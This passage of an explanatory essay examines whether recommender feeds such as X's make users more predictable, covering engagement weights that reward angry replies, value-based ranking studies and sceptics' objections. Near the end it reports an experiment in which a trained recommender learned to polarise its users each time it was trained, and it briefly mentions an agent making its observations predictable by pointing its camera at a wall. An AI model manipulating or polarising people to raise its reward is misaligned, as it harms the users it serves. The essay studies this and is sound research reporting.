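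Such concentration can make a person easier to predict. If someone reposts equally from four accounts, the entropy of which account comes next is 2 bits. If the feed changes the shares to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits. Similar users who concentrate on the same account also become more alike. But the person's tastes may not have changed, and the feed may have made the reposts more regular only by changing which posts the person saw. A prediction-seeking agent could similarly make its observations more predictable by pointing its camera at a wall.

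There is also some evidence of self-fulfilling predictions. Li and Gao cite research by Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), which found that recommendations pull people's ratings towards those the system predicted for them. If a shop tells a customer that she will probably give a film four stars, she may rate it closer to four than she otherwise would. Most social media feeds, however, don't tell users how the system expects them to respond.

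Li and Gao also cite a field study in which personalised recommendations made people's consumption more similar. Feeds may contain rules that counter this. For example, X's code lowers the scores of further posts by the same author to keep the feed varied.

A platform could test whether its users have changed, or only what it shows them, by filling a small share of the feed with randomly chosen posts. If a user's responses to the random posts became more predictable over time, the user would have changed. If only the responses to selected posts became more predictable, the system would have become better at choosing posts. The platform would also need to compare these users with people who didn't use the algorithmic feed, since tastes can become more stable with age or habit.

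### Posts that clash with users' values

Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in X's algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). A feed that mainly gave people more of the same should do the opposite. The finding comes from a study led by researchers at Stanford University, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 715 US users about 19 kinds of values, such as tolerance and hedonism. In September and October 2024, the researchers used a browser extension to collect posts from each person's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person chose.

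Most of the accounts people followed shared their values, the researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, so the users' choice of accounts does not explain these posts. People engaged with plenty of posts they agreed with, mainly by liking them, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes.

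The additive formula shows how this can happen. In the weights that X released in 2023, a like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Suppose the system predicts the following reactions to two posts:

| Post | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the user agrees with | 4% | 0.1% | 0.034 |
| One that angers the user | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.070 |

The first post would get about four times as many reactions, but the second has twice the score. A system that follows this formula will rank the second post higher, even though the system doesn't aim to make the user angry and hasn't changed what the user values.

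This fits a system that seeks engagement better than one that seeks predictable observations. A prediction-seeking system would rank a post the user was certain to ignore above either of these two. The study doesn't rule out Russell's argument, because someone who argues with every post from the other side is also predictable. But it was observational and compared feeds over one short period, so it can't show that the feed made people more argumentative. The system could have gotten the same replies by learning habits they already had.

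The effect was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers' evidence suggests that Democrats disagreed more with the posts they replied to, so the algorithm got a stronger signal to show them such posts. Epstein told 404 Media that X might just have more right-wing content, and that the study could not determine the reason.

Designers can change this behaviour by changing what the system rewards. Li and Gao report that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the values it published in August 2026. If the weight of a like stayed the same, the post that angers the user would still score slightly higher in the example, at 0.0275 against 0.025. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had also given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

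Unlike the Stanford researchers, Li and Gao treat likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies as more thoughtful ones. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts that linked to unreliable sources, compared with 46% for reliable ones. They simulated a version of X's algorithm that holds back a post unless it predicts enough replies or reposts with comments. This version showed people less unreliable content without losing engagement, while adjusting the weights alone had little effect or made things worse. The Stanford results suggest that this approach could make a feed more reliable but also increase the number of posts that people object to, since an angry reply would count as a thoughtful one.

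*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested ranking by users' stated values instead. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people set how much weight their feeds gave to different values. The resulting order had an average rank correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement-driven feed, which means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. When people changed a single value, they recognised the feed that reflected their choice in 72.6% of cases. Epstein warned that such a feed could become an echo chamber.

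### Doubts about whether feeds make people predictable

Sceptics accept that a capable enough system would have an incentive to make its users more predictable. But they doubt that current feeds do this, because changing someone's behaviour is much harder than finding posts that suit their existing interests.

Pinterest's data support part of this objection. Wang and colleagues tried to predict which occasional users would become regular ones, starting from about a thousand possible signals. Given one user who became regular and one who didn't, their model would correctly identify which was which about 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A system that predicts such changes this poorly would struggle to cause them in a particular person.

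However, Narayanan's point that recommender systems are more accurate in the aggregate applies here too. Pinterest's home page experiments each used 1.5% of its traffic for three or four weeks, which was enough to detect changes of about 0.1%. A gain of that size could come from changing users or from matching posts to them better.

A second doubt is whether feeds change preferences or only tell people about things they already like, as with the chess channel. The experiment on X is harder to explain this way, because it changed people's political priorities and their opinions about a war. But even these changes could result from new information. Someone who reads more posts about crime may come to see crime as more urgent without any change in what they care about.

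It is also unclear how much real systems gain by planning. Facebook's published account of its notification system, for example, doesn't establish whether a bandit would have worked as well as reinforcement learning.

A system may learn to influence people even when it gains little by doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their trained system with a simple rule that recommended posts at random for the first ten steps, then kept to the source with the most clicks per post. The rule wasn't designed to polarise users, though it might do so by accident, since about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side. It earned about as much reward as the trained system, yet the system learned to polarise its users first every time the researchers repeated the training.
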